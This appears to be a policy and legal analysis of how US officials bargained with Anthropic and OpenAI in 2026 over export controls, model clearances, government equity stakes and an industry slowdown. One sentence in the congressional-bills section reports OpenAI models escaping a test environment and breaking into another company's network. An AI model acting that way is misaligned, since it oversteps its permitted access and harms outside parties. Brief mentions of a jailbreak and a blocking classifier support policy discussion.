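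**Early access to the next model** is related to the government's general interest in hacking risks, but not to the danger of the model whose release it is holding up. Requiring it for a licence would contradict Trump's June order, but companies cannot enforce that order in court. A developer would have to argue that export law lets Commerce control this model but not demand access to a different one. Officials could reply that access to the successor will help them decide sooner next time, which is true and would probably persuade many judges.

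Officials might ask a developer to serve the military without usage limits. Under section 4815, Commerce grants licences to carry out the policy of the export-control law, and better terms for the Pentagon are hard to fit into that policy. Removing a ban on autonomous weapons, for example, would not stop a foreign user from hacking a bank. The constitutional objection is less certain. If the Defense Production Act allows the President to order a company to supply the military on these terms, officials could say that they are asking only for something the government could command, but that reading of the Act is disputed. A developer might also claim that its limits express its views, though courts may regard them as ordinary contract terms.

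**Dropping a lawsuit.** The First Amendment protects the right to petition the government, which includes suing it. If Commerce refused a licence until Anthropic abandoned its case against the Pentagon, the company could rely on *Perry* and on the retaliation rules it has already used in that case. Officials have more room to ask if the lawsuit challenges the hold itself, because parties routinely give up their claims when they settle. In *Town of Newton v. Rumery* (1987), the Supreme Court enforced a man's promise not to sue a town in return for the dismissal of criminal charges against him. It did so because he had agreed voluntarily, with a lawyer's advice, and the prosecutor had a legitimate reason for the deal.

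Giving the government shares in a developer would not reduce the risk of hacking. If Commerce demanded shares in exchange for a licence, the company could argue that they were a forbidden fee, that Congress had not authorised the acquisition, and that the government was taking property without paying for it. The US Steel precedent would not help Commerce much, because it rests on a statute about foreign purchases. *Wilkie* would still make an extortion charge unlikely, since the shares would go to the government. A company can also offer shares without being threatened, and such a gift is much harder to challenge. Deutscher (2026), in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*, relayed a report that White House officials had discussed a donation of OpenAI shares with Altman for over a year.

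The government cannot order a company to endorse the president's party, so it cannot make an endorsement a condition of a licence. Criminal law is also more useful against demands for political support than against the other demands, because the benefit goes to a private recipient the official has chosen. Prosecutors could consider the bribery statute, and a separate law makes it a crime to promise certain federal benefits as a reward for political support. If the benefit were a campaign donation, prosecutors would probably need proof of an explicit exchange, which a careful official would avoid putting in writing.

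Prosecutors also work for the same administration as the officials they would be charging. A 2024 Supreme Court ruling gives presidents broad immunity for official acts but does not cover their subordinates. A later administration could usually charge those subordinates within five years, unless the President had pardoned them.

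## What was exchanged in the disputes of 2026

In a letter on June 30, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, listed the company's promises, and kept the right to restore the controls if it broke them. This is the year's best-documented exchange, and most of it concerned security. OpenAI also made changes before officials cleared GPT-5.6, but it has not described them. No good evidence links either release to company shares, a dropped lawsuit or better terms for the military.

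### Signs of a trade

Officials and companies can both deny a private bargain, so outsiders usually have to infer one. The table ranks four kinds of evidence from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | What it suggests | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit terms that tie clearance to a promise | An exchange took place | Regulators routinely attach safety conditions, and the company may have promised only what it already planned |
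| A demand unrelated to the stated risk | Officials used the delay to get something else | The company had its own reasons to offer it |
| Different treatment of comparable models | Officials were responding to something other than the danger | The models or their safeguards differ, or officials learned from the earlier case |
| A concession shortly before or after a hold | The two may be connected | Coincidence |

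Explicit terms rank highest as evidence of a trade because they do not require guessing anyone's motive. But a trade can be proper, as when a restaurant cleans its kitchen to get its licence back. An unrelated demand is better evidence of abuse, provided that officials made it and the company did not volunteer the concession.

Comparing models is harder, because no two are exactly alike and the government's test of hacking ability is classified. Timing is weak evidence by itself, since the government had dealings with an AI company almost every week that summer. It is more useful for ruling out explanations, because a proposal that predates a dispute cannot have begun as a concession to end it, although it may have become more attractive once the dispute started.

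### The partial clearance of June 26

Two weeks after the June order, Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's co-founder and chief compute officer. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the letter let more than 100 US institutions listed in an annex, including large companies and government agencies, use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick also exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, so the company's foreign researchers could work on the model again.

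Many earlier users still had to wait. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that about 200 firms had access to Mythos earlier in June. The organisations on the new list were all American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Lutnick did not mention Fable 5, presumably the model whose absence cost Anthropic the most revenue.

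Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he did not elaborate. "Releases" could mean anything from sharing a launch schedule to letting officials choose the customers. Lutnick kept the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time". His other requirements would "remain in effect until further notice", as quoted in Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026).

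A partial clearance is useful in a negotiation because the company gets something back and still has a reason to cooperate over the rest. A cautious regulator would also clear a model in stages, starting with vetted organisations that defend computer systems. People familiar with the talks told Wingrove and Metz that officials had promised to lift the restrictions once Anthropic dealt with their security concerns. If that account is right, officials had at least named a condition for ending the hold that was related to its purpose.

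### The terms of June 30

Lutnick's second letter removed the licence requirement for both models. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, lists three commitments by Anthropic:

- to detect and address security risks proactively
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases
- to inform the government of malicious activity

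*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) gives the same three, citing a copy of the letter seen by Reuters. Lutnick added that Commerce could reimpose a licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments".

This meets the strongest test because Anthropic made promises, Commerce lifted the controls, and Lutnick named the penalty for breaking the promises. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* concluded that the conditions "read as the price of getting back online". Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export administration at Commerce under George W. Bush, called the outcome "good news" but said the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to Paubox, a technology vendor.

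Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, describes a new classifier that blocks the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also lists commitments to the government that go well beyond the reported wording of Lutnick's letter.

| What Anthropic did or promised | Connection to the reported flaw |
|---|---|
| Trained a classifier to block the technique | Direct |
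| Tell officials about significant jailbreaks and misuse, and let them test the new safeguards | Close |
| Send officials its threat reports before publishing them | Close |
| Give officials early access to future models, with Anthropic staff to help the testers | Same kind of danger, different models |
| Set up teams for "shared government priorities" and provide computing power for testing and research | Partial |
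| Help write a voluntary security standard for the industry | Indirect |

### Whether the terms went beyond the risk

Anthropic's promise of early access to future models clearly went beyond the flaw in Fable 5, but the company had reasons to make it that were unrelated to the order. It had let government testers examine its models for nearly two years. Shortly before the order, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* warned that AI was advancing much faster than political institutions could act. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported on June 10 that he wanted Trump's executive order to go further and make testing mandatory. Because Anthropic's CEO had already called for mandatory testing, the company's agreement to voluntary testing three weeks later was not clearly a concession.

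Anthropic may still have given more than it otherwise would have. Amodei wanted a rule that applied to every developer, while these commitments applied only to Anthropic. Anthropic wrote that the commitments combined existing work with new proposals but did not identify which were which, so outsiders cannot measure what the order added.

The computing power most resembles a concession. Anthropic called it a "significant compute allocation" and gave no figure. Part of it is easy to justify because testers need computers to run a frontier model, but research on "shared government priorities" could cover much more than testing. Officials had wanted capacity from Anthropic before. In April, the White House argued that the company might not have enough for both new partners and the government. However, the reported text of Lutnick's letters does not mention computing power, and the company may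 have volunteered it.

The published terms also mention no new check on users' nationality or location, and Anthropic described none when it restored Fable 5 worldwide. Yet Lutnick had banned foreign users in the June order because of the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what the company had changed to address foreign access. Either the two sides agreed on private measures, or officials cared mainly about the jailbreak and used the rule on military intelligence because it was available.

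The value of the new classifier is hard to judge. According to Anthropic, the government's testers examined the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If the old ones already deserved that description, the fix was probably a modest improvement. Anthropic also said the new classifier would block harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Officials might reply that they asked for a fix on June 12 and eventually got one.

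As reported, nothing in either letter concerns the Pentagon. Anthropic kept its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons and did not drop its lawsuits, and the Pentagon did not withdraw its supply-chain designations. If Commerce wanted to trade the models' release for an end to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, it either did not ask or did not succeed.

Commerce kept its claim to power over hosted models, since Lutnick lifted a licence requirement without conceding that he had lacked the authority to impose it. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, noted that the letter of June 26 still expressly addressed deemed exports, the legal theory that had brought foreign users in the United States under the ban. With its models back on sale, Anthropic had little reason to challenge that theory in court, though no source reports that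 it promised not to.

Spencer Fane noted that the terms of the commitments remain undisclosed. Lutnick did not define what would count as a breach, so Anthropic has to guess how much cooperation is enough. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" and said the risk of another shutdown could hang over the company's share offering. That risk gives Anthropic a reason to offer officials more in later dealings, even if they never mention the letter again.

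### Whether officials treated similar models alike

Anthropic tested eight older or weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could produce the same attack demonstration that Amazon's researchers had obtained from Fable 5. Commerce restricted none of the eight. However, officials were worried about what else a Mythos-level model might do once somebody got past its safeguards, so the lack of restrictions on the other models is not strong evidence of unequal treatment.

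GPT-5.6, which officials reportedly put in the same class as Mythos, is therefore a better comparison.

| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Status when officials intervened | Already on sale | Not yet released |
| Company's response to the first request | Declined | Agreed |
| Form of the restriction | Legal order | Request |
| Access during the restriction | None | Selected partners |
| Length | 18 days | 13 days |

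Officials were harder on Anthropic, but within two weeks they had also intervened against its main rival, which weakens the theory that they were simply punishing a company they disliked. In a June 18 letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, the four House members who questioned the order could still write that the action "concerned a single AI model". Eight days later, GPT-5.6 was also available only to a short list of partners.

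The companies' different responses explain much of the gap. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official said that Anthropic's reaction to the flaw had led to the controls and damaged trust. A regulator may reasonably be stricter with a company that seems to ignore a warning. But the same account implies that refusing a request carried a penalty, and that risk pressures companies to comply. One comparison isn't enough to tell whether the government was being reasonably strict or punishing a refusal, particularly since withdrawing a product from sale is more disruptive than postponing its launch.

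### What OpenAI changed

On July 9, the day GPT-5.6 went on general release, Sam Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with the administration. He described a "collaborative back and forth" with officials including Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did not say what the changes were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*).

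Altman spoke on the record and was the person best placed to know, but he did not say what the changes were or whether clearance had depended on any of them. Both facts matter for judging whether there was a trade. The changes may have been tighter filters, which would fit the two further weeks of testing that OpenAI had announced. Or they may have concerned who got access or what the company would report to officials. Altman said government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick", and he expected the next review to go more smoothly.

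Altman had an interest in suggesting that the delay had made GPT-5.6 safer, and in sounding cooperative, because OpenAI would soon need clearance for another model. The administration has not published a list of what it asked for. Anthropic's case is easier to assess only because Lutnick wrote two letters and reporters saw them. OpenAI received a request instead of an order, so officials had no controls to withdraw and no need to write down any terms.

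### The proposed 5 per cent stake

Six days after OpenAI postponed the full launch of GPT-5.6, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had discussed giving the US government 5 per cent of its shares. The stake would be worth about $42.6 billion at the $852 billion valuation from OpenAI's March funding round, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. Altman had reportedly raised the idea with Trump, Lutnick and Bessent. Lutnick and Bessent were also his counterparts in the talks over GPT-5.6.

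The timing looks bad, and a government stake in OpenAI has no connection with hacking risk. Tom's Hardware relayed a report that Lutnick had warned Altman not to release the model without prior approval. Someone could easily conclude that OpenAI was offering the government shares to get its model released.

The history of the proposal suggests otherwise. Altman first suggested a government stake in early 2025, more than a year before GPT-5.6, and OpenAI proposed a "public wealth fund" in a policy paper in April 2026. Deutscher was already writing about possible stakes on June 5, and Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) reported that Trump spoke about them publicly that day, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. This was a week before the order against Anthropic and three weeks before the limited launch of GPT-5.6.

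Altman also wanted every leading American developer to contribute the same share. The proposal was modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil wealth and pays residents a yearly dividend. A company buying a favour for one product would not normally ask its competitors to pay as well. A less generous reading is that a levy on everyone would leave OpenAI no worse off relative to its rivals and earn Altman credit for the idea. Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would take part.

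The price is another reason for doubt. Spread over the 13 days of delay, $42.6 billion comes to about $3.3 billion a day. Anthropic's reported annual revenue rate that spring was $30 billion, or about $82 million a day. OpenAI's shareholders would have been foolish to pay so much to avoid a two-week delay. A stake might make more sense as a way to win goodwill for many future releases. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* quotes an investor in both companies as saying the plan looked like a "political move" to gain favour with the administration.

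OpenAI could not have delivered the shares in time, because the talks were at an early stage and a deal would probably have needed an act of Congress. Officials cleared GPT-5.6 within a week of the report, with no stake agreed. Altman said the coverage contained "a lot of inaccuracies" but did not identify them, so it is unclear which parts he disputed.

### A government that owns what it reviews

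Even a government stake in OpenAI acquired for innocent reasons would create a conflict of interest. Axios wrote that the government would have "a vested interest" in deciding whether to limit an OpenAI release. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, raised the same worry. The government would gain if OpenAI's models launched early and its competitors' models launched late, so officials might approve a risky OpenAI model too quickly or find more problems than usual in a rival's.

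If a hold on a new model reduced OpenAI's value by 2 per cent, the government's 5 per cent stake would lose about $850 million, which is small beside the federal budget. The stake would also have a small effect in the invented example of bargaining over a hold, where the developer loses $20 million a day and a 5 per cent owner bears $1 million of that. Adding this to the government's own daily cost of $5 million would lower the expected concession from $333 million to about $311 million.

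The political incentive could be much stronger, because a president can boast about a rising share price, as Trump has done with Intel. An official who proposed delaying an OpenAI launch would then be proposing to damage an investment the President had publicly praised.

If a public fund held the same share in every large developer, officials would be less tempted to favour OpenAI over Google or Anthropic. But the government would still benefit from higher valuations across the group, which might make officials reluctant to hold back any of them. Officials would also have a reason to protect those companies from a newcomer outside the fund. Government testers learn about a model's strengths and flaws months before investors do, so a fund that bought or sold shares would need to be kept well away from that information.

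Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in June that would give the public a far larger stake, 50 per cent of the voting shares of US AI companies. He valued the resulting fund at $7 trillion, enough by his office's estimate to pay every American $1,000 a year. His proposal has a different motive from a trade over release dates, but it would create a larger version of the same conflict.

Anthropic appears to have stayed out of the equity talks. PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) cited a Reuters source who said in early July that the company and the White House had not discussed a government stake. Anthropic has supported a related idea, however. Axios noted that the company had argued in a policy paper for capital accounts that would give everyone a share in the gains from AI, with priority for people whose jobs AI threatens.

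On September 28, *TIME* asked Trump why the government did not take shares in the frontier laboratories as it had in Intel. He answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). He ruled out nationalising the companies and said the Intel stake had made the government about "$60 billion". As of early December, no AI developer appears to have agreed to give the government a stake.

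### What the companies asked for in September

Companies can also seek concessions from officials. Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that on September 12 the four largest American developers endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours. Amodei had called for the change in an essay, and Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Amodei also wanted an antitrust waiver so that the companies could coordinate.

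Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. If each company will slow down only when it believes the others will too, the companies need to talk, and those talks may be illegal. Amodei therefore asked for a narrow exemption for certain conversations about safety, with the government as a mediator.

David Sacks, who by then chaired the President's council of science advisers, refused the next day. In a post on X quoted in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he told the companies to slow down without asking for anything in return. He wrote that the easiest way for them to avoid building superintelligence was to agree not to build it, and he accused them of wanting antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel".

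Sacks also rejected an approval process that would supersede product liability, the law that makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by their defective products. Approval would be valuable to a developer if it worked as a defence in court. Sacks's objection predated that weekend. In August he had complained that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences, according to Fortune (2026). Amodei replied to critics of regulation that its effect depends on what the rules contain, and that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies.

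The companies were in a poor position to bargain because they had said publicly that slowing down was necessary for safety. Officials could ask why the government should give them anything in return for it. But Sacks's reply did not address the coordination problem. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that does not.

His answer was also not a formal decision, because a presidential adviser cannot grant or refuse an antitrust exemption. Fully protecting the companies would need legislation, since private plaintiffs can still sue even if the Justice Department chooses not to prosecute. Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the department's antitrust division, had said in April that his team talked "every single day" about information-sharing among AI companies, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

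The companies went ahead without an antitrust exemption. Two days after Amodei's essay, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and an OpenAI executive then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. According to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), the plaintiffs relied almost entirely on public statements and did not claim that the safety concerns were fake. They argued that Amodei's request for a waiver proved that the companies knew the legal risk. The alleged victims include paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

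The plaintiffs also pointed out that no agency had compelled the slowdown, so the companies cannot say they were obeying an order. This may give officials leverage. They could offer to support an exemption in return for cooperation over releases, or hint at an investigation if a company refused. No source reports that they have done either. Critics on the left distrust the request for different reasons. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it "a ruse".

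### Verdicts

In this section, a trade counts as shown if a document or an on-the-record statement ties the concession to the clearance, and as suggested if the evidence fits a trade and an innocent explanation about equally well.

| Alleged exchange | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic made security commitments to end the export controls | Shown | Lutnick listed them and reserved the right to reimpose controls after a breach |
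| Anthropic gave more than the reported flaw required | Suggested | It promised early access and computing power, but had long worked with government testers |
| Anthropic gave way to the Pentagon to get its models back | Unsupported | It kept its usage limits and its lawsuits |
| OpenAI made changes in return for clearance of GPT-5.6 | Suggested | Altman confirmed changes, but not their content or whether clearance depended on them |
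| OpenAI offered shares in return for clearance of GPT-5.6 | Unsupported | The idea was more than a year old, and officials cleared the model without a stake |
| OpenAI offered shares to win general goodwill | Suggested | An investor saw it that way, but Altman had long argued for a public fund |
| Officials gave antitrust relief or an approval process in return for a slowdown | Unsupported | Sacks publicly rejected both, and the companies went ahead without them |

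## How courts, legislatures and review rules can limit bargaining

Courts did little in 2026 to limit how federal officials bargained with AI developers over release dates. One of Anthropic's customers challenged the June export order, but Commerce lifted the order before a judge ruled, and nobody is known to have sued over the request to OpenAI. Congress could write rules for reviewing models, including deadlines and a requirement to give written reasons. By early December its members had asked many questions and drafted several bills, none of which had become law.

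### What a judge can review

Most challenges to federal agencies rely on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a 1946 law that lets judges set aside unreasonable or badly explained decisions. A company can usually invoke it only against a "final agency action". In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the Supreme Court held that an action is final when the agency has finished deciding and the result has legal consequences. The request to limit GPT-5.6 had no legal consequences, since OpenAI could lawfully have launched anyway. The government's best defence in court would be the White House official's claim that timing was up to the companies.

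Lutnick's June order clearly had legal consequences, but most of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) does not apply to export-control decisions. To challenge the order, Anthropic would have had to argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

It is hard for a company to win by arguing that an agency exceeded its powers. In 2020 Commerce put a Chinese textile company on an export blacklist over alleged forced labour in Xinjiang. The company argued that the law did not let Commerce blacklist anyone for human-rights violations. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the listing, because a company that cannot sue under the Administrative Procedure Act must show that the agency plainly broke a specific command in the statute. The Supreme Court has since compared such claims to a "Hail Mary pass",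 a desperate long throw in American football.

Commerce's theory that remote use of a model is an export is weak, but a judge could agree that it is weak and still not find the order plainly forbidden. However, importers persuaded the Supreme Court that Trump's emergency tariffs exceeded his powers, so a claim that officials exceeded their powers sometimes succeeds even against a president who cites an emergency.

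Companies can bring constitutional claims against informal threats too, as the publishers in *Bantam Books* showed. Anthropic did so successfully in its San Francisco case against the Pentagon. At the July hearing, Judge Lin called the government's position "really troubling", according to Michigan Public, and she ruled for the company four weeks later. Her earlier preliminary injunction was quick by the standards of federal courts, but it still came 17 days after Anthropic sued, almost as long as the 18 days Commerce took to lift its order on Fable 5.

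### Reasons that officials invent

In 2018 Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Internal documents showed that he had been pursuing the question since early 2017 and that his staff had looked for an agency willing to request it. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), Chief Justice Roberts wrote for a majority of five that the official reason "seems to have been contrived". The Court sent the decision back to Ross for a genuine explanation. The government was running out of time to print the forms and dropped the question.

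Roberts accepted that officials can have political motives, or further reasons they do not mention, without breaking this rule against pretext. Ross lost because the only reason he gave had so little to do with his decision.

A lawyer could point to a similar mismatch in the June order. Lutnick cited a regulation about foreign military intelligence, while other officials talked about a jailbreak, and Commerce lifted the order without announcing any new check on foreign users. But Ross's opponents had internal documents and won under the APA, which Anthropic could not have used. Anthropic could have used the mismatch only as evidence for a constitutional claim, for example that officials were punishing it for its speech. The government could plausibly have answered that officials in a hurry chose the quickest legal tool they had.

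### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government on June 23 in federal court in Washington (*Legion Legaltech v. United States*). The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that the company asked a judge to cancel the June order and planned to seek an injunction in the meantime. Anthropic was not a party.

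Legion is American, but some of its software developers are Canadians who work from Canada. The order would therefore have shut them out even if Anthropic had found a way to check its users' nationality. In its complaint, Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" and argued that it could never recover the ground it lost while the model was unavailable, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026).

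Legion said that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argued that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud, and that all frontier models can find flaws in code. It added that Anthropic "took no independent action" to cut off its access, as quoted in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. This matters because the users in *Murthy* lost by failing to show that the government, rather than the platforms, had caused their harm.

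Anthropic's reaction to Legion's case shows why a developer may leave lawsuits to others. When asked about the case, Anthropic said it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter. The company was willing to sue the government, and already had two lawsuits against the Pentagon. But the Pentagon had already cut it off, while the Commerce Department still controlled when its newest models could return.

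Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and Legion then dropped the case. The date of the dismissal is unclear, but it came by July 31, when Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, published *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", but no judge ruled on that question. Spencer Fane also wrote the analysis that described Lutnick's June 30 letter as a ceasefire, and it was not a neutral observer because it represented Legion.

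Legion might have kept the case going. Courts dismiss a case as moot when a ruling would no longer make a practical difference, but the government cannot always make a case moot by stopping the conduct being challenged. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), officials had removed an American from the No Fly List and said they would not put him back on the information they then had. The Supreme Court unanimously let his case continue because those steps did not show that officials would not do the same thing again.

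Lutnick promised even less, since he expressly kept the right to reimpose the controls. Legion could also have invoked an exception for actions that are too short to litigate and likely to recur, but the government would have answered that nobody knew whether a future order would affect a model Legion used. Even if Legion had won, it probably would not have been compensated, because the federal government generally doesn't have to pay damages unless it has consented to. A small company had little reason to keep paying lawyers once its developers had the model back.

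### Questions from Congress

Legislators can ask about pressure that no court would review. On June 18, four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions about the order in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). They asked about the order's legal basis, when officials had first raised their concern with Anthropic, and whether officials had given the company a chance to fix the problem. They also asked whether other public models had the same ability, whether Commerce had tested every model against the same standard, and who would decide when to restore access. They asked for answers by June 26.

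Commerce does not appear to have published a reply. Kessler came closest in his July testimony, reported by S&P Global, when he defended the order without giving criteria for imposing or lifting such controls. He also declined to confirm that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

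The hearing was about the bureau's budget, which gives Congress some leverage over it. BIS wanted $301 million for enforcement, up from $122 million. Members could refuse the increase until Commerce explained its standards, or forbid it to spend money on certain kinds of orders. Withholding the money would also hinder efforts to catch chip smugglers, which the same budget funds.

Members disagreed about the order itself. CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration’s Anthropic order* quotes Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, as saying the administration was right to treat AI hacking as a national security issue. Bennie Thompson, the committee's top Democrat, objected that White House political appointees were making the decisions instead of experts.

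On August 3, five Democratic senators sent the White House and several departments more searching questions. In the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), they asked what legal authority officials relied on when they told a developer to modify a model, "formally or informally", including when they raised the prospect of an export control. They also asked how officials recorded such demands. Honest answers would have revealed much of what remains unknown about GPT-5.6. The senators asked for a reply within 30 days, and none appears to be public. In October, Gold reported that two Democratic senators were still asking how much industry had influenced the unpublished review framework.

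### Bills on model review

Members of Congress have proposed several kinds of oversight, which differ most in who could stop a release. The strictest use government testers. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a testing programme in the Energy Department, with fines of at least $1 million a day for deploying an advanced system without taking part. The American AI Security Act and the unpublished Senate draft of September 2026 would also require review or create a power to block releases.

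Private auditors would carry out most of the oversight under the Great American AI Act. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* explains that no federal agency could veto a model's release. Large developers would have to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model no later than its launch, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Jay Obernolte, a Republican who signed the June letter, and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the bill with four colleagues. CAISI would certify the auditors and receive their reports, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Officials could not trade clearance for concessions under this system because developers would not need clearance to release a model. But officials would still have the export power, so a developer with a good audit could receive the same letter that Anthropic did.

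Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who also signed the June letter, wanted the government to have "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models" (Office of Rep. Lieu, *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*). He was responding to a July incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's network. The models were in an internal evaluation, so a review before public release might not have prevented the breach.

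These bills will lapse with the current Congress in early January 2027. *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) reported that the industry coalition Chamber of Progress was already asking the new Democratic-led Congress for safety standards. Some Republicans are interested too. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reported that seven of the 26 founding members of a House AI safety caucus formed in November are Republicans. Trump can still veto any bill that Congress passes.

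### The case for informal power

Tim Wu defends agency threats as faster than rules and easier to abandon, and the events of June 2026 fit that defence fairly well. An ordinary federal regulation often takes more than a year to write, and repealing one normally requires another round of public comment. The administration imposed and dropped its limit on GPT-5.6 within two weeks. Some of the relevant knowledge is also secret, such as which flaws the National Security Agency has found in widely used software.

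Wu thought threats suited the period just after a new technology appears, while formal rules made more sense for settled industries. On this view, threats let officials regulate while they learn what the rule should be. Officials writing a detailed rule in early 2026 would not yet have known what Mythos Preview could do.

Wu's argument justifies some of what officials did in 2026. A request for a two-week preview of a model with strong hacking abilities is about as modest a precaution as the government could take. But other companies can learn from a threat only if they can see it, and a threat is temporary only if a rule eventually replaces it or the agency drops it. Officials made their requests privately and have not published the procedure that followed. Kessler told the House committee that he expected more rules on frontier releases. Asked about his bureau's rulemaking in general, he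 also said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

### Amodei's proposal and its critics

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked for a law before the June order. In 2025 he wanted developers to disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risks before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. By June 2026 he went further, arguing, as quoted by Rozenshtein, that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model that presents unacceptable risks "in light of third-party assessment". He also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

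Such a law would give developers a procedure that a judge could enforce, which they lacked in June. Officials would also benefit, because they would no longer need to stretch a regulation about military intelligence to cover a chatbot. Rozenshtein concluded that Congress would have to set standards and a process if Washington meant to control when models are available. The five senators agreed, and added that customers who cannot predict access to American models will turn to Chinese ones. Some of their evidence was thin. They noted that one blacklisted Chinese laboratory's share price had roughly doubled after the Fable order, but share prices in this industry also jump for other reasons, such as a new model.

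Some critics object to the power itself. The R Street Institute warned that any future administration could now use the export power against any company "that becomes inconvenient". It was writing about Lutnick's order, but a loosely worded statute would create the same danger and remove the legal doubts that now discourage officials from using the power often. EFF, a digital-rights group that fought the encryption controls of the 1990s, objects that restricting access to AI threatens free expression "without making us any safer". A review might also cost a small developer proportionately more than it costs Anthropic, which has staff for dealing with government testers, so Amodei's proposal could benefit his company even if it is sincere.

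His safeguard against favouritism is the hardest part to write. A media merger in 2025 shows what can go wrong. Skydance needed permission from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to take over the broadcast licences of Paramount, the owner of CBS, while Trump was suing CBS over its editing of an interview with his election opponent. Paramount settled the lawsuit for $16 million in early July. About three weeks later the FCC approved the merger, after Skydance promised to appoint an ombudsman for complaints of bias and to have no diversity programmes.

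The FCC's chairman denied that the lawsuit had affected the review, and nobody has proved otherwise. But Congress requires the commission to decide whether a transfer serves the "public interest", a phrase broad enough to cover almost any demand. The commission's 180-day target for reviews is informal, and it missed the target in this case without legal consequence. An AI model statute with similar wording would give officials firmer authority to bargain and few limits on what they could ask for.

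### Deadlines in other reviews

Other approval systems have had decades to discover how officials and companies behave under a deadline.

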